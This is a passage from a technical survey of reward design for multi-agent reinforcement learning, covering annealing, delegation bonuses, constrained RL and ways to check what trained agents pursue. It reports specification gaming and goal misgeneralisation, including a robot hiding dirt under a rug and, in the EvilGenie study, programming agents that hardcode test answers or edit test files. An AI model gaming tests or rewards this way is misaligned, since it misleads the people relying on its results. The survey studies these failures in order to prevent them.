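Abboud and Gal use the theorem to guide their design and don't claim that their trained network meets the theorem's conditions. The network takes as input only one agent's surroundings and action at a time, and it learns from 16-step segments instead of whole episodes.

### Faithful to a flawed reward

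All of these guarantees preserve the designer's original reward, including its mistakes. If letting enemy shields recover earns more than winning under a StarCraft reward, it still earns more after the designer adds a potential, because both returns shift by the same amount. MATE's controller would also learn to let the shields recover and damage them again if its task reward counted that damage.

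The guarantees also describe best policies and equilibria, but a training run may find neither. The tests of ARMS show how far training results can be from what the guarantees describe. Agents moved around a 20-by-20 grid with obstacles, and each received a new goal whenever it reached the last one. A route planner marked waypoints, and stepping onto one earned 0.01. To make the reward sparse, Abboud and Gal delivered it only every 20 steps. The table gives the total waypoint reward at the end of training with one of the two algorithms they used, averaged over ten runs.

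| Agents | No shaping | Potential based on distance to the goal | ARMS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1,115 | 1,414 | 2,117 |
| 16 | 1,213 | 1,307 | 2,156 |
| 32 | 1,023 | 1,077 | 2,072 |

The potential helped only a little, perhaps because it ignored obstacles when measuring distance. Adding it provably left the task unchanged, but that guarantee doesn't ensure that a potential gives agents useful information.

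ARMS earned by far the most reward, but its agents hardly ever reached a goal. With 16 agents, the whole team reached about one goal every two episodes of 256 steps. Abboud and Gal explain that agents could step back and forth over a waypoint and collect the reward on half of their steps. This wasn't the best policy even under the flawed reward, since walking to the goal would have earned reward on nearly every step. The agents got stuck doing this because they and the reward network were learning from each other. When agents blocked one another or moved back and forth, the network had little other behavior to compare, so it had no basis for rewarding anything better.

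More random exploration partly broke the cycle. When Abboud and Gal raised the setting that controls it from 0.023 to 0.35, the 16 agents reached about 8 goals per episode, and a team of 32 went from about 3 to 30. On maps they hadn't seen before, the 32 agents also collided a little over half as often as agents trained without shaping. The final waypoint reward in training could be lower at the higher setting, even though the agents were reaching more goals.

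## Setting the weights during training

Most of the methods so far fix the weights before training starts. A designer can instead let them change as the agents learn. This reduces the need for hand-tuning, which even experts sometimes get wrong. But the designer must still choose the schedule the weights follow, the score used to compare weights, or the limit the weights enforce, and a bad choice can do as much damage as a bad weight.

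### Reducing added rewards to zero

Annealing means starting an added reward at full weight and reducing it to zero as training goes on. With one added term f, the reward after t episodes of training is

R = task reward + w(t) f

The designer chooses the starting weight and how fast it falls. Carroll's team gradually reduced the weight on the Overcooked bonuses to zero, so their agents finished training on the task reward alone.

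The schedule determines how much time the agents have to adjust. Suppose the repeatable bonus for pressing the switch in the exit example starts at b = 2 and falls linearly to 0 over 1,000 episodes. For the first 320 episodes, b is above 1.36 and the best policy is never to leave. For the next 580, the best policy is to press the switch until the last moment and then leave. Leaving at once is best only in the last 100 episodes, after b falls below 0.2. By then the agents may have stopped exploring, so they could keep pressing the switch even though leaving at once would score higher.

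Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) describes annealing on a much larger scale. Kimi K2.5 is a language model from the company Moonshot AI that can divide a task among as many as 100 sub-agents working in parallel. An orchestrator decides when to start sub-agents and what to ask of them. Kimi Team trained only the orchestrator and used frozen earlier versions of the model as sub-agents, because a correct final answer doesn't show that every sub-agent did its part. The orchestrator's reward is

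r = λ₁ r_parallel + λ₂ r_finish + r_perf

- r_perf measures how well the orchestrator solved the whole task.
- r_parallel rewards it for starting sub-agents. Without this term, it can fall into "serial collapse", doing all the work itself and never finding out whether delegation helps.
- r_finish rewards it when sub-agents complete their subtasks. This discourages "spurious parallelism", in which it starts many sub-agents without dividing the task sensibly.

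An orchestrator could still exploit the two added terms by handing out trivial subtasks, which sub-agents would nearly always complete, and collecting both rewards. Kimi Team therefore reduced λ₁ and λ₂ to zero during training, so that the final policy would optimise the task outcome. In its announcement of the model, Kimi describes this as encouraging parallel work early and gradually shifting the focus to task success.

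Kimi Team also limited the orchestrator's time in a way that favours parallel work. For each stage of a task, they counted only the orchestrator's own steps and those of the slowest sub-agent. If the orchestrator takes 1 step and three sub-agents take 10, 12 and 30, the stage counts as 31 steps instead of the full 53. Splitting the 30-step job into two equal halves would cut the count to 16. Adding a needless sub-agent that takes 5 steps would leave the count at 31, so this measure neither rewards nor penalises needless delegation.

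*Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* describes the two added terms differently, with r_parallel as a reward for real speedup over working serially and r_finish as a reward for all sub-agents terminating. The company's own definitions, a reward for starting sub-agents and another for completed subtasks, better explain why it needed both terms. A reward for real speedup wouldn't encourage useless sub-agents in the first place, and a sub-agent can terminate without completing anything.

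Kimi Team define the reward without giving values for λ₁ and λ₂, and the survey notes that the exact schedules aren't public. It also finds too little detail about the training data and comparison runs to reproduce the result. Kimi Team report that dividing the work made wide-ranging searches up to 4.5 times faster and raised their accuracy score from 72.8% to 79.0%. These figures compare the swarm with a single agent, so they don't show how much the added rewards or their removal contributed. Parallel work increased during training even as the reward for it shrank, perhaps because of the step limit and because Kimi Team chose tasks that are hard to finish serially.

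### When a delegation bonus pays for quantity

A constant bonus for delegation can work if its definition limits how much an agent can collect. Gandhi, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Agent Optimization*, trained language models that can hand subtasks to new copies of themselves, which can delegate in turn. Each copy receives

R = s + λ × (average success of the sub-agents it started)

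where s measures success at its own task on a scale from 0 to 1. Gandhi and colleagues set λ to 0.4 for a test on very long documents, to help the model start delegating, and to 0 for two other tests. In one of those, a crafting game, the untrained model already solved some tasks by delegating.

They then used the crafting game to compare this bonus with one that pays for the number of successful sub-agents. With λ = 0.4, the two versions give very different rewards:

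| Behaviour | Bonus for success rate | Bonus for number of successes |
|---|---|---|
| Solves the task alone | 1 | 1 |
| Solves it with one successful sub-agent | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Solves it with ten successful sub-agents | 1.4 | 5 |
| Fails, but ten sub-agents succeed at theirs | 0.4 | 4 |

Under the bonus for numbers, the model launched more and more sub-agents on easy, unnecessary subtasks. Each training step took longer, and the success rate collapsed after step 40 of 50. Training with the bonus for success rate stayed stable.

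A smaller weight would have weakened the incentive but not removed it, because the reward has no penalty for starting a sub-agent and every extra success adds to it. Gandhi and colleagues avoided the problem by defining the term differently. Even their version gives a reward of 0.4 for one needless sub-agent, so a designer who wants the model to delegate only when it helps would still have reason to reduce the weight to zero later.

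### Letting match results choose the weights

A designer who doesn't know the right schedule can let an outer loop adjust the reward weights. Agents learn from the weighted reward in an inner loop, and the outer loop compares them on a separate selection score and changes their reward weights. The selection score can be the sparse task reward, because the outer loop only has to rank agents that have already learned something.

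Liu, Lever and colleagues (2019), in *Emergent Coordination Through Competition*, used this approach, called population-based training, for simulated two-a-side football. Each of 32 agents had its own weights for four reward terms: scoring, conceding, running towards the ball and moving the ball towards the opponents' goal. The procedure works as follows:

1. Four agents drawn at random play a match, and each learns from its own weighted reward.
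2. The result updates their Elo ratings, a measure of playing strength that comes from chess.
3. If an agent's expected win rate against another chosen agent falls below 47%, it copies that agent's network and settings, including the reward weights.
4. The procedure makes random changes to the copied settings, and the agent continues to learn.

After copying, an agent collects fresh experience before it resumes learning, and it must wait before it can copy again or pass on its own network. This keeps one early leader from quickly taking over the population.

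The weights changed in ways that would be hard to plan. The population first reduced the penalty for conceding almost to zero, then raised it again near the end of training, so the agents learned to attack before they learned to defend. The reward for running towards the ball soon lost importance relative to the other terms. At first, teammates both chased the ball, but later they spread out and made more long passes. None of the four terms rewards passing, so passing evidently helped them win.

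It is harder to say how much the search over weights contributed. Liu and colleagues added components to their method one at a time, but their main comparison doesn't include a version with added rewards at fixed weights. The outer loop also tuned learning rates and the amount of exploration, which may account for part of the improvement. The method also needs a lot of experience. Two versions took 22 billion and 35 billion steps to match the reference teams.

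The selection score can also mislead the search. A rating based on match results measures how well an agent does against the opponents it happens to meet. In a tournament among ten previously trained teams, Liu and colleagues found three that formed a loop:

- A won or drew 59.7% of its matches against B.
- B won or drew 71.1% against C.
- C won or drew 65.3% against A.

Elo ranked B first and A only fifth, and predicted that B would beat A 62% of the time. Liu and colleagues therefore used a weighted mix of these three teams as opponents in their final evaluation, chosen by a method that prevents many similar teams from distorting the result. One version of their agents had the highest Elo rating of all those they trained, but another eventually did better against this mix. Selecting weights by wins within a population can therefore favour agents that are good at beating that population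 but weaker against others.

### Calculating how a weight affects the trained policy

Population-based training changes weights at random and keeps the ones that perform well. *Behavior Alignment via Reward Function Optimization* (Gupta, Chandak and colleagues, 2023) introduces BARFI, a method that instead estimates which direction to move the weights. Its inner level trains a policy on a mixture of the task reward and the added reward. Its outer level adjusts the mixture to raise the trained policy's return on the task reward alone.

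A small example shows the calculation. Suppose a robot's policy is just its speed, θ. The task reward is −(θ − 1)², which is highest at a speed of 1, and a badly chosen added reward is −(θ − 3)², with weight w. Training on the sum leads to

θ = (1 + 3w) / (1 + w)

At w = 1, the robot drives at a speed of 2 and its task reward is −1. A small increase in w raises the speed at a rate of 0.5 per unit of w, and a small increase in speed lowers the task reward at a rate of 2 per unit of speed. Multiplying these rates shows that the task reward falls at a rate of 1 per unit of w, so the outer level should reduce w. Halving w to 0.5 lowers the speed to 1.67 and raises the task reward to −0.44.

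A neural network has no such formula for its trained policy. Gupta and Chandak's team use the fact that the learning update is zero once training has converged. If the reward weights change slightly, the policy must shift just enough to make the update zero again, which lets the team estimate how the policy responds. BARFI also adjusts the discount factor and is biased toward low values, which favour rewards that arrive soon after the action that earned them. The reward weights can differ from state to state, and BARFI can also add a learned reward term of its own.

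Gupta, Chandak and colleagues compared BARFI with simply adding the two rewards, using two standard single-agent tasks. In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and in MountainCar it rocks a weak car back and forth to climb a hill.

| Task and added reward | Plain sum | BARFI |
|---|---|---|
| CartPole, bonus for copying a good policy | 498.9 | 487.2 |
| CartPole, bonus for copying a bad policy | 9.0 | 475.5 |
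| MountainCar, bonus for copying a good policy | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| MountainCar, bonus for high speed | 0.63 | 0.90 |

BARFI lost little performance when the added reward was helpful and avoided most of the harm when it was misleading. In a grid world with a reward of 100 at the goal and a repeatable bonus of 50 in the centre, it learned a negative weight for the bonus, which removed the incentive to circle there.

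They also put the CartPole bonuses into the formula for potential-based shaping and got the opposite result. The bonus for copying a good policy led to a score of 9, and the bonus for copying a bad policy led to 500. This doesn't contradict the theorem about potentials, because these bonuses depend on the agent's actions as well as the state. An agent that keeps taking the favoured action gets γ − 1 times the bonus at each step, which is negative, so the formula penalised the behaviour the designer meant to encourage.

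The outer level needs a task return that responds to small changes in the weights. If no policy ever finishes the task, the return is zero under every mixture and doesn't indicate how to adjust the weights. The exit example has a similar difficulty, because the best policy stays the same until the weight crosses a threshold. BARFI depends on policies that shift gradually as the weights change, and Gupta and Chandak's team tested it only with single agents. In a team, a small change in a weight can also move the agents from one equilibrium to another, and the calculation does not predict such a jump.

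### Setting a limit instead of a penalty

For hazards, a designer may find it easier to say how many events are acceptable than how much each should cost. Constrained reinforcement learning takes a limit d on the expected number of events per episode and finds the penalty during training. The penalty per event, λ, is called a multiplier. After each round of training, the algorithm measures the average number of events, C, and updates

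λ ← max(0, λ + η(C − d))

where the step size η sets how fast the multiplier moves. It rises while the team exceeds the limit and falls when the team is below it, but never goes below zero.

Suppose the designer of the exit example allows 0.1 hits per episode and sets η = 12. The multiplier starts at zero, and the team learns the best policy before each update.

| Update | λ before | Best policy | Expected hits | Change in λ | λ after |
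|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Short route | 0.3 | 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 2.4 | Short route | 0.3 | 12 × 0.2 = 2.4 | 4.8 |
| 3 | 4.8 | Long route | 0.05 | 12 × (−0.05) = −0.6 | 4.2 |

The algorithm finds the threshold of 4 without the designer calculating it. If each step subtracted 0.2 from the reward instead of 0.1, the threshold would double to 8. With a fixed penalty of 5, the team would then return to the short route, whereas the multiplier would keep rising until the team changed its route. Some curricula also raise a penalty during training, but they follow a schedule set in advance, regardless of the number of hits.

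The multiplier doesn't settle. After the third update it falls to 3.6, the team returns to the short route, and the multiplier jumps to 6. From then on, training repeats a cycle of five updates in which the team takes the short route once and the long route four times. The average over the cycle is exactly 0.1 hits per episode, the designer's limit, but no single policy in the cycle has that average. If training stops when the team is taking the short route, the designer gets a team with 0.3 hits per episode, three times the limit. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues avoid this problem by letting the weights keep changing after training.

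A badly chosen limit can do as much harm as a badly chosen penalty. If the designer allows 0.3 hits or more, the multiplier stays at zero and the limit has no effect. If the designer allows only 0.02, neither route is safe enough, and the multiplier rises to around 268, where taking the long route scores the same as staying inside. To average 0.02 hits, the team has to stay inside in 60% of episodes. With a limit of zero, the team eventually stops leaving altogether.

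The multiplier λ can also rise too early. A team moving at random has 0.6 hits per episode, so the first update would raise λ to 6. Such a team does better by staying put once the penalty reaches about 1/3. When it stays put, it has no hits, so λ falls by 1.2 per update and reaches zero after five updates. The team can then try again, which it could never do under a fixed penalty. But it may repeat this cycle many times before it learns a safe route. A smaller step size would give it longer to learn before the penalty takes effect.

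### Limits for several agents

When several agents can cause hits, the designer can set one limit for the team or a separate limit for each agent. Suppose two robots in different parts of a building choose their routes independently. The long route takes 10 more steps than the short one for robot A and 30 more for robot B. It saves each robot 0.25 hits, so A switches to it at a penalty of 4 and B at a penalty of 12.

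With a team limit of 0.35 hits and a single multiplier for both robots, λ rises from 0 to 3 and then to 6. At 6, A takes the long route and B still takes the short one. Their hits total exactly 0.35, so λ stops changing. The extra steps on A's route reduce the team's reward by 1. If each robot instead has its own limit of 0.175, both have to take the long route half the time, and the extra steps reduce the team's reward by 2 on average. The team limit therefore reduces reward less, but B takes six-sevenths of the hits. A designer who cares about damage to each robot has to set a limit for each one.

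When agents have separate rewards, a limit can be impossible to meet. In the inspection game, raising the fine doesn't lower the carrier robot's equilibrium violation rate of 25%. If the designer sets a limit of 10% and uses the fine as the multiplier, the fine will keep rising indefinitely.

A 5% limit on the violations the patrol catches would appear to work, but only because the patrol checks less often as the fine rises.

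### A robot that hides dirt

A limit or a penalty can target specification gaming directly if the designer knows which events to count. *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (Osei, 2026) tested this with one simulated robot on a five-by-five grid with four patches of dirt and a bin. The robot can take one patch at a time to the bin, or cover dirt with a rug. A sensor counts the cells that don't look dirty, so dirt under a rug earns the same credit as dirt in the bin. The true reward counts only dirt that reaches the bin.

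Osei trained one robot on the sensor reading and another on the same reading minus 2 for each time it covered dirt or ended an episode still carrying a patch.

| | Sensor reading only | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Final sensor reading | 23 | 23 |
| Patches covered | 2 | 0 |
| Patches delivered to the bin | 0 | 2 |

The sensor can't tell the two robots apart, although one hid dirt and the other removed it.

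Osei explains the penalty's effect with an identity. By the end of an episode, every patch that no longer looks dirty is in the bin, under a rug or still in the robot's grip. The rise in the sensor reading therefore equals the number of deliveries plus the number of cost events. If each cost event carries a penalty of λ, the total reward, leaving aside discounting and some extra shaping, is

deliveries + (1 − λ) × cost events

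At λ = 0.5, the robot gains half a point for hiding a patch. At λ = 1, hiding dirt earns nothing and the reward equals the number of deliveries. At Osei's value of 2, the robot loses a point for each hidden patch. The identity also implies that if the sensor reading rises by 3 under a strict cap of one cost event, the robot must have delivered at least two patches.

Osei didn't test such a cap and kept the multiplier at 2 throughout. The experiment also doesn't isolate the penalty's effect, because the penalised robot trained for 800 episodes instead of 500, and half of each training batch came from demonstrations of honest cleaning. When ordinary experience gradually overwrote these demonstrations in an earlier version, the robot's true performance fell back towards that of the robot without a penalty.

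The penalised robot still had some of the problem, as Osei's accounts include one remaining cost event for it. This must be a patch it was still carrying at the end, since it covered no patches. The results come from one map and one final test run per robot, and the figures don't fully agree. Both robots finish with the same sensor reading on the same map, but Osei reports a rise of 2 for one and 3 for the other.

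The identity holds because Osei built the environment and could list every way of fooling the sensor. If the robot could also push dirt behind the bin, and the designer hadn't thought of this, the robot could meet any limit on cost events while still hiding dirt.

### Letting a language model write the rewards

The methods above need a designer to choose the events that the reward terms record. Urgun and Gungor gave this job to a language model in their Overcooked experiments. The model receives a description of the task and a list of what the game can measure, then writes short programs that calculate an added reward for each cook. The search runs in the following steps:

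1. The model writes four programs.
2. An automatic check rejects programs that give inconsistent outputs or fail when data is missing, and caps how large the rewards can be. The model gets a few attempts to repair programs that crash.
3. New agents train from scratch on the task reward plus each program's output, multiplied by a fixed weight.
4. The search ranks the programs by the task reward that their agents earn, ignoring the added rewards.
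5. The model sees the results and writes four more.

The model also receives three measurements of how the cooks work together: how unevenly the program divides rewards between them, whether they tend to receive rewards at the same time, and how closely their actions depend on each other. These measurements can influence what the model writes next but not which program wins.

The table shows the average task reward per episode with no added reward and with the best program from each round.

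| Kitchen | No added reward | Best of first round | Best of second round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 148 | 180 | 188 |
| Forced Coordination | 32 | 55 | 103 |
| Coordination Ring | 13 | 102 | 153 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 231 | 322 | 381 |

In Coordination Ring, where the cooks have to pass each other in a circular corridor, the average number of invalid deliveries also fell from 11.3 to 0.85.

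Picking the highest of four scores can exaggerate the improvement considerably. Suppose four equally good programs each averaged 150, with a standard deviation of 25 between training runs. The best of the four would then score about 176 on average. An effect that large could explain much of the gain in Cramped Room, but not the gain in Coordination Ring. Urgun and Gungor report how much scores varied between test episodes, but not between training runs, so the size of the effect is unknown.

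They also compared the programs only with the bare task reward, so the experiment doesn't show whether a language model can improve on the usual Overcooked bonuses.

Because programs are ranked by task reward, one that leads the cooks to collect ingredients without delivering soup will score badly, however much added reward they earn. But the ranking carries over any flaws in the task reward. Here each program's score comes from cooks that trained together, so the search could favour programs that teach habits a human partner wouldn't understand. And if the task is so hard that no program leads to a single success, every program scores zero and the search can't rank them.

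To save computing time, Urgun and Gungor trained agents for only 21 rounds of updates before scoring a program. Such short trials favour rewards that help quickly and may miss exploits that agents discover later. In one StarCraft battle, for instance, the damage reward would have passed a short trial, because the MA-Trace agents won almost every match before they learned to keep enemies alive.

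## Checking what the agents pursue

Even specialists often write rewards that miss their purpose, and the resulting agents can still look competent. A designer can test the reward or the trained agents in several ways, but each test misses some faults.

### Thirty experts and one small task

In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) gave 30 people with a background in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, an hour to train one agent in a grid world. The grid has 16 or 36 cells, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent is hungry on every step unless it has just eaten, and it can eat only when it isn't thirsty. It becomes thirsty with probability 0.1 per step and must then return to the water. Its score is the number of steps, out of 200, on which it isn't hungry.

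Each participant chose an algorithm, its settings and a reward. The reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not. All the available algorithms could learn from a sparse reward of 1 for each step without hunger, yet 97% of participants added something to it.

Booth and colleagues first found that 16 of the 30 submitted rewards (53%) failed to encode the task. They tested this with value iteration, which calculates a nearly optimal policy from the rules of the environment, so bad luck in training couldn't affect the result. They compared the best policy under each participant's reward with the best policy under the sparse reward. A reward passed if both policies scored equally well for every placement of the food and water. With the food and water in adjacent corners, 25 rewards passed, but only 14 passed with them in opposite corners.

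Most participants (83%) set the rewards by judging how good each situation was compared with the others. One gave 1 for being neither hungry nor thirsty, 0.3 for being only hungry, −0.35 for being only thirsty and −1 for being both. Under this reward, the best policy is to stay at the water and keep drinking, because the agent collects 0.3 repeatedly. A repeatable bonus for pressing a switch has the same flaw. Only 30% of participants mentioned that rewards add up over time. One of them warned against giving a positive reward for being hungry but not thirsty, but then submitted a reward that gave 0.5 for it.

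The second finding was that 68% of participants overfitted their reward, tuning it to one algorithm or set of settings at the expense of others. Booth and colleagues trained new agents on every reward each participant had tried, using three standard algorithms. They counted a participant as overfitting if, with at least one algorithm, agents trained on a discarded reward scored at least 20,000 points more than agents trained on the submitted one. Points are totals over 5,000 episodes, so this margin equals 4 extra steps without hunger per episode. One participant discarded a reward that led to 138,092 points with one algorithm and submitted another that led to 1,031.

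This second figure is less reliable. It covers only the 22 participants who tried several rewards and whose final choice passed in the easier layouts, and 15 of them met the definition. The margin is small, and a discarded reward had three chances to win. The test also did not use the participants' own algorithms and settings, with which the submitted rewards may have worked well.

### Why good behaviour doesn't reveal the goal

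Participants wrote 107 different rewards that share the same best policy in the easier layouts, so someone who saw only that policy couldn't tell which reward had produced it. Training results still varied widely. One reward led to about 46 steps without hunger per episode under one algorithm and almost none under another. Booth and colleagues ranked the rewards under each algorithm by how well the trained agents did, then compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. It was 0.25 for one pair of algorithms and between −0.08 and 0.13 for the other five pairs.

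The exit example has the same ambiguity. The long route scores best at any penalty between 4 and 268 per hit, so a team that takes it may have trained with a penalty of 5 or of 250. The difference would matter if the building gained a third route with 40 steps and no hazard. That route would return 6, which is less than the long route returns at a penalty of 5 (8.15) but more than it returns at a penalty of 250 (−4.1).

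A trained agent can also pursue something it was never rewarded for. In goal misgeneralisation, an agent stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) demonstrated this in a maze of keys and chests. The agent received a reward for each chest it opened and none for collecting keys, but it needed a key to open a chest. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so keys were scarce and worth fetching.

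The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Occasionally it left chests unopened and spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displays in a corner of the screen.

Changing the weights would not have corrected this, because the reward for chests was right and keys already had a weight of zero. The training mazes gave the agent little reason to distinguish pursuing keys from pursuing chests. Marklund and colleagues warned that designers may mistake a state's value for its reward, and the agent appears to have learned a similar mistake from a correct reward.

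The same thing happened in later experiments with CoinRun, a platform game in which the only reward is for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with the coin always at the right-hand end of the level still ran to the end when the coin was in the middle, typically ignoring it. Varying the coin's position within the last fifth of the level during training was enough for the agent to find coins anywhere.

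A success rate can hide this kind of failure. *CoinRun* (2023) reports that an agent trained with the coin at the end of the level didn't seek out the coin when its position was random, and kept moving to the right after passing it. The agent still got the coin in 59.13% of levels, but a baseline agent got it in 55.50%. The trained agent's small lead could come from being better at avoiding monsters and lava.

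### What partners can hide

An agent's partners are part of its environment, so a fault may stay hidden until the partners change. Suppose two robots train together in the exit building, and the first always walks straight to the exit. The second could learn either to go to the exit or to follow the first robot, and both behaviors would earn the same return in training. If it learned to follow, it would stop whenever a new partner stopped to wait.

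Partners can also hide a flaw in the reward. Suppose the switch on the long route works only while another robot holds down a lever, and the training partner never does. The repeatable bonus for the switch then has no effect, and the team leaves promptly. If a later partner holds the lever, an agent that is still learning may learn to earn more by pressing the switch repeatedly until time runs out.

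Some evidence of this comes from Overcooked. The agent that put onions in its partner's tomato soup had trained with a pool of partners, but all of them made onion soup. Testing every possible team is rarely practical, because with just ten kinds of partner, a single agent could have 220 different groups of three teammates.

### Recording each reward term

An easy first check is to record the total from each reward term during training, along with a measure of task performance that isn't part of the reward. The table shows both for the exit example, with a hazard penalty of 10 and a repeatable bonus of 1 for pressing the switch.

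| Policy | Exit | Steps | Hits | Switch | Total | Total without the switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leave at once | 10 | −1.6 | −0.5 | 0 | 7.9 | 7.9 |
| Press 17 times, then leave | 10 | −5 | −0.5 | 17 | 21.5 | 4.5 |

The last column shows a loss that is not visible in the success rate or the total, and the switch column shows where the loss comes from.

Knox and colleagues recommend defining the true reward and any shaping reward separately and reporting the return under each. Of the ten driving papers they studied most closely, eight used shaping rewards. None of the eight described this separation, and only three reported returns at all. Without these figures, a reader can't tell whether a car crashes because it learned badly or because crashing earns it more reward.

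This check would have caught the StarCraft agents that kept enemies alive, since their win rate fell as their return rose. It fails when an exploit also inflates the separate measure. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) studied programming agents that could cheat by writing the expected test answers into their code or by editing the test files. Adding tests hidden from the agents improved detection only minimally. A language model judge was highly effective at detecting cheating in unambiguous cases.

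### Turning weights into exchange rates

Before training, a designer can convert the weights into a quantity that people have views about. For a driving reward, Knox and colleagues calculate how many kilometres a car must drive per crash for driving to score as well as staying parked. If G is the return of a trip and p is the share of trips that succeed, the two options score the same when

G(parked) = p × G(success) + (1 − p) × G(crash)

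There are then p/(1 − p) successful trips for every crash. The calculation assumes that a crash happens halfway through a trip, which gives

km per crash = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × length of a trip

In an example from Knox and colleagues, staying parked returns −5, a successful trip 10 and a crash −10. Driving and staying parked therefore have the same expected return when 25% of trips succeed, or one success for every three crashes. If trips are 1 km long and crashes happen halfway through on average, the reward favours driving when the car covers more than 0.83 km per crash.

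A reward can put single outcomes in the right order and still fail this check. In *How to Specify Aligned Reinforcement Learning Problems*, Knox assigns 10 to a success, 0 to staying parked and −50 to a crash. A car that succeeds on nine trips in ten and crashes on the other then averages 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4 per trip, which is higher than the parked car's 0.

A designer can also use the formula to calculate the crash penalty needed for a target crash rate. Suppose staying parked returns 0, trips are 1 km long and the designer wants at least 100,000 km per crash. The crash penalty must then be about 100,000 times as large as the reward for a successful trip. Some algorithms clip every reward to a fixed range, such as −1 to 1, which would make the two equal in size. Knox lists clipping among the pitfalls of reward design.

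Such a heavy penalty could teach an unskilled car never to move, so Knox and colleagues suggest starting training with a smaller one and raising it to the true weight as the car improves.

Exchange rates reveal weights that nobody would accept once they understood them. They don't show what an agent has learned, and they cover only the outcomes the designer thought to compare.

### Looking for bad behaviour that scores well

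The designer can also write down a clearly bad trajectory and a better one and compare their returns. Knox and colleagues compared a trip that ends in a crash halfway with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine driving rewards they could check gave the crash a higher return. This can easily happen when a reward gives points for progress. If a car gets 1 point for each of the four stretches of road it covers before crashing and −1 for the crash, its return is 3, while the parked car's return is 0.

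If bad behaviour has already appeared in training, they suggest estimating the return of that trajectory, then changing it as little as possible to remove the bad behaviour and estimating again. A higher return for the bad version points to a loophole in the reward, while a lower one suggests that the agent hasn't learned well enough, as with the models that went back and forth over one arrow in the text version of the boat race.

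In small environments, a program can search for exploits by computing the best policy for a reward. Booth and colleagues used value iteration to do this for every reward in every layout. The choice of layouts mattered a great deal, since 11 of the 16 faulty rewards would have passed a test with food and water only in adjacent corners. In larger environments, the practical substitute is to train an agent on the reward and watch what it does, but this reveals only the exploits that the agent finds.

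Unhackable proxies are so rare that a thorough search will nearly always find a pair of policies that the proxy ranks in the wrong order. The designer therefore has to judge how bad the higher-scoring policy is and how likely agents are to learn it. Knox and colleagues saw no catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers, perhaps because the designers had already removed them by trial and error. They found a subtler loophole in a racing game, where a reward for staying near the middle of the track kept the car from taking the best line.

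### Retraining with other weights

Retraining with different weights shows how much the agents' behaviour depends on the guessed weights. In the exit example, halving the penalty changes the best route if the penalty is 5, but not if it is 50.

It helps to include a run that multiplies every weight by the same number. Any change in behaviour must then come from the learning process, as it did when Bates and colleagues divided all their cyber-defence agents' penalties by 10.

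The results may also hold only for the algorithm and settings used. Booth and colleagues trained simple agents on 5,196 rewards and ranked the rewards by the agents' scores. The rankings with discount factors of 0.99 and 0.8 were almost unrelated, with a Kendall's τ of 0.07. Chance could explain some of this, because they trained only ten agents per reward and setting. But when they repeated the most extreme case 1,000 times, agents trained on that reward still scored far worse at 0.99 than at 0.8. To measure a weight's effect, a designer therefore needs several training runs for each value and preferably a second algorithm.

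Designers can also misjudge a reward if they test it only in short training runs. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers usually train the final agent for longer than the agents they used to choose the reward, which gives the final agent more time to find exploits.

Retraining with different weights doesn't show which behaviour is right, and it misses goals that don't depend on the weights. The maze agent, for example, was rewarded only for opening chests. Doubling that reward would not have changed the training mazes, so the agent would have had the same reason to value keys.

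### Changing the level or the partners

To find out what an agent has learned to pursue, the designer needs situations where the possible goals lead to different behaviour. For example, *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) uses a version of the keys-and-chests maze to compare the true goal of collecting chests with a proxy goal that also rewards keys.

| Maze | Best behaviour if only chests count | Best behaviour if keys count too | Does the maze separate the goals? |
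|---|---|---|---|
| 3 keys, 10 chests | Fetch keys and open chests | Nearly the same, with keys collected somewhat earlier | Hardly |
| 10 keys, 3 chests | Fetch keys only when they speed up opening chests | Take long detours to collect every key that can be reached | Usually |

Even in the second maze, an agent that picks up a spare key may have the right goal, because collecting several keys on one short detour can be the fastest way to open several chests.

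The designer can also test agents by changing their partners. To test whether a robot is heading for the exit or following its partner, the designer can pair it with a partner that walks away from the exit. Partners trained with other reward weights provide some variety, and a scripted partner can create the exact situation in which two goals lead to different behavior.

An agent that does badly in such a test may be unable to cope with the new situation. The CoinRun baseline helped with this problem because it gave an idea of how often an agent gets the coin in passing. These tests also find only the wrong goals that somebody thought to check for. In CoinRun, for example, running to the end of the level and reaching the coin look like the same goal until someone moves the coin.

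### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

A formal distance compares two rewards without training any agents. Karwowski and colleagues' angle between reward functions is one such measure.

Take the robot that can clean any combination of three rooms and earns 1 for each. If the rooms are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, the angle between the two rewards is

arccos(4.5 / (√3 × √7.25)) ≈ 15°

where 4.5 is the sum of the products of matching weights, and the square roots are the lengths of the two lists of weights. If the third room is worth 3 instead, the angle grows to about 25°. As Skalse and colleagues showed, the proxy is unhackable on this short list of behaviours in the first case and hackable in the second.

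EPIC, a distance between reward functions that Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed in 2020, removes differences due to potential-based shaping or scale, then measures how closely the remaining rewards correlate over a chosen set of transitions. Designers can use it to compare two rewards that look different but express the same task. The measured distance depends on which transitions they include.

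The main limitation of reward distances is that someone has to supply the true reward, and a designer who could write it down exactly would have less need for a proxy. Distances are more practical for comparing two candidate rewards, or for checking a learned reward in a test environment where the true one is known. A small distance also doesn't guarantee a small loss, because a slight change in a weight can cross a threshold where the best behavior changes or, in a team, lead the agents to a different equilibrium.

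### Testing the evaluator

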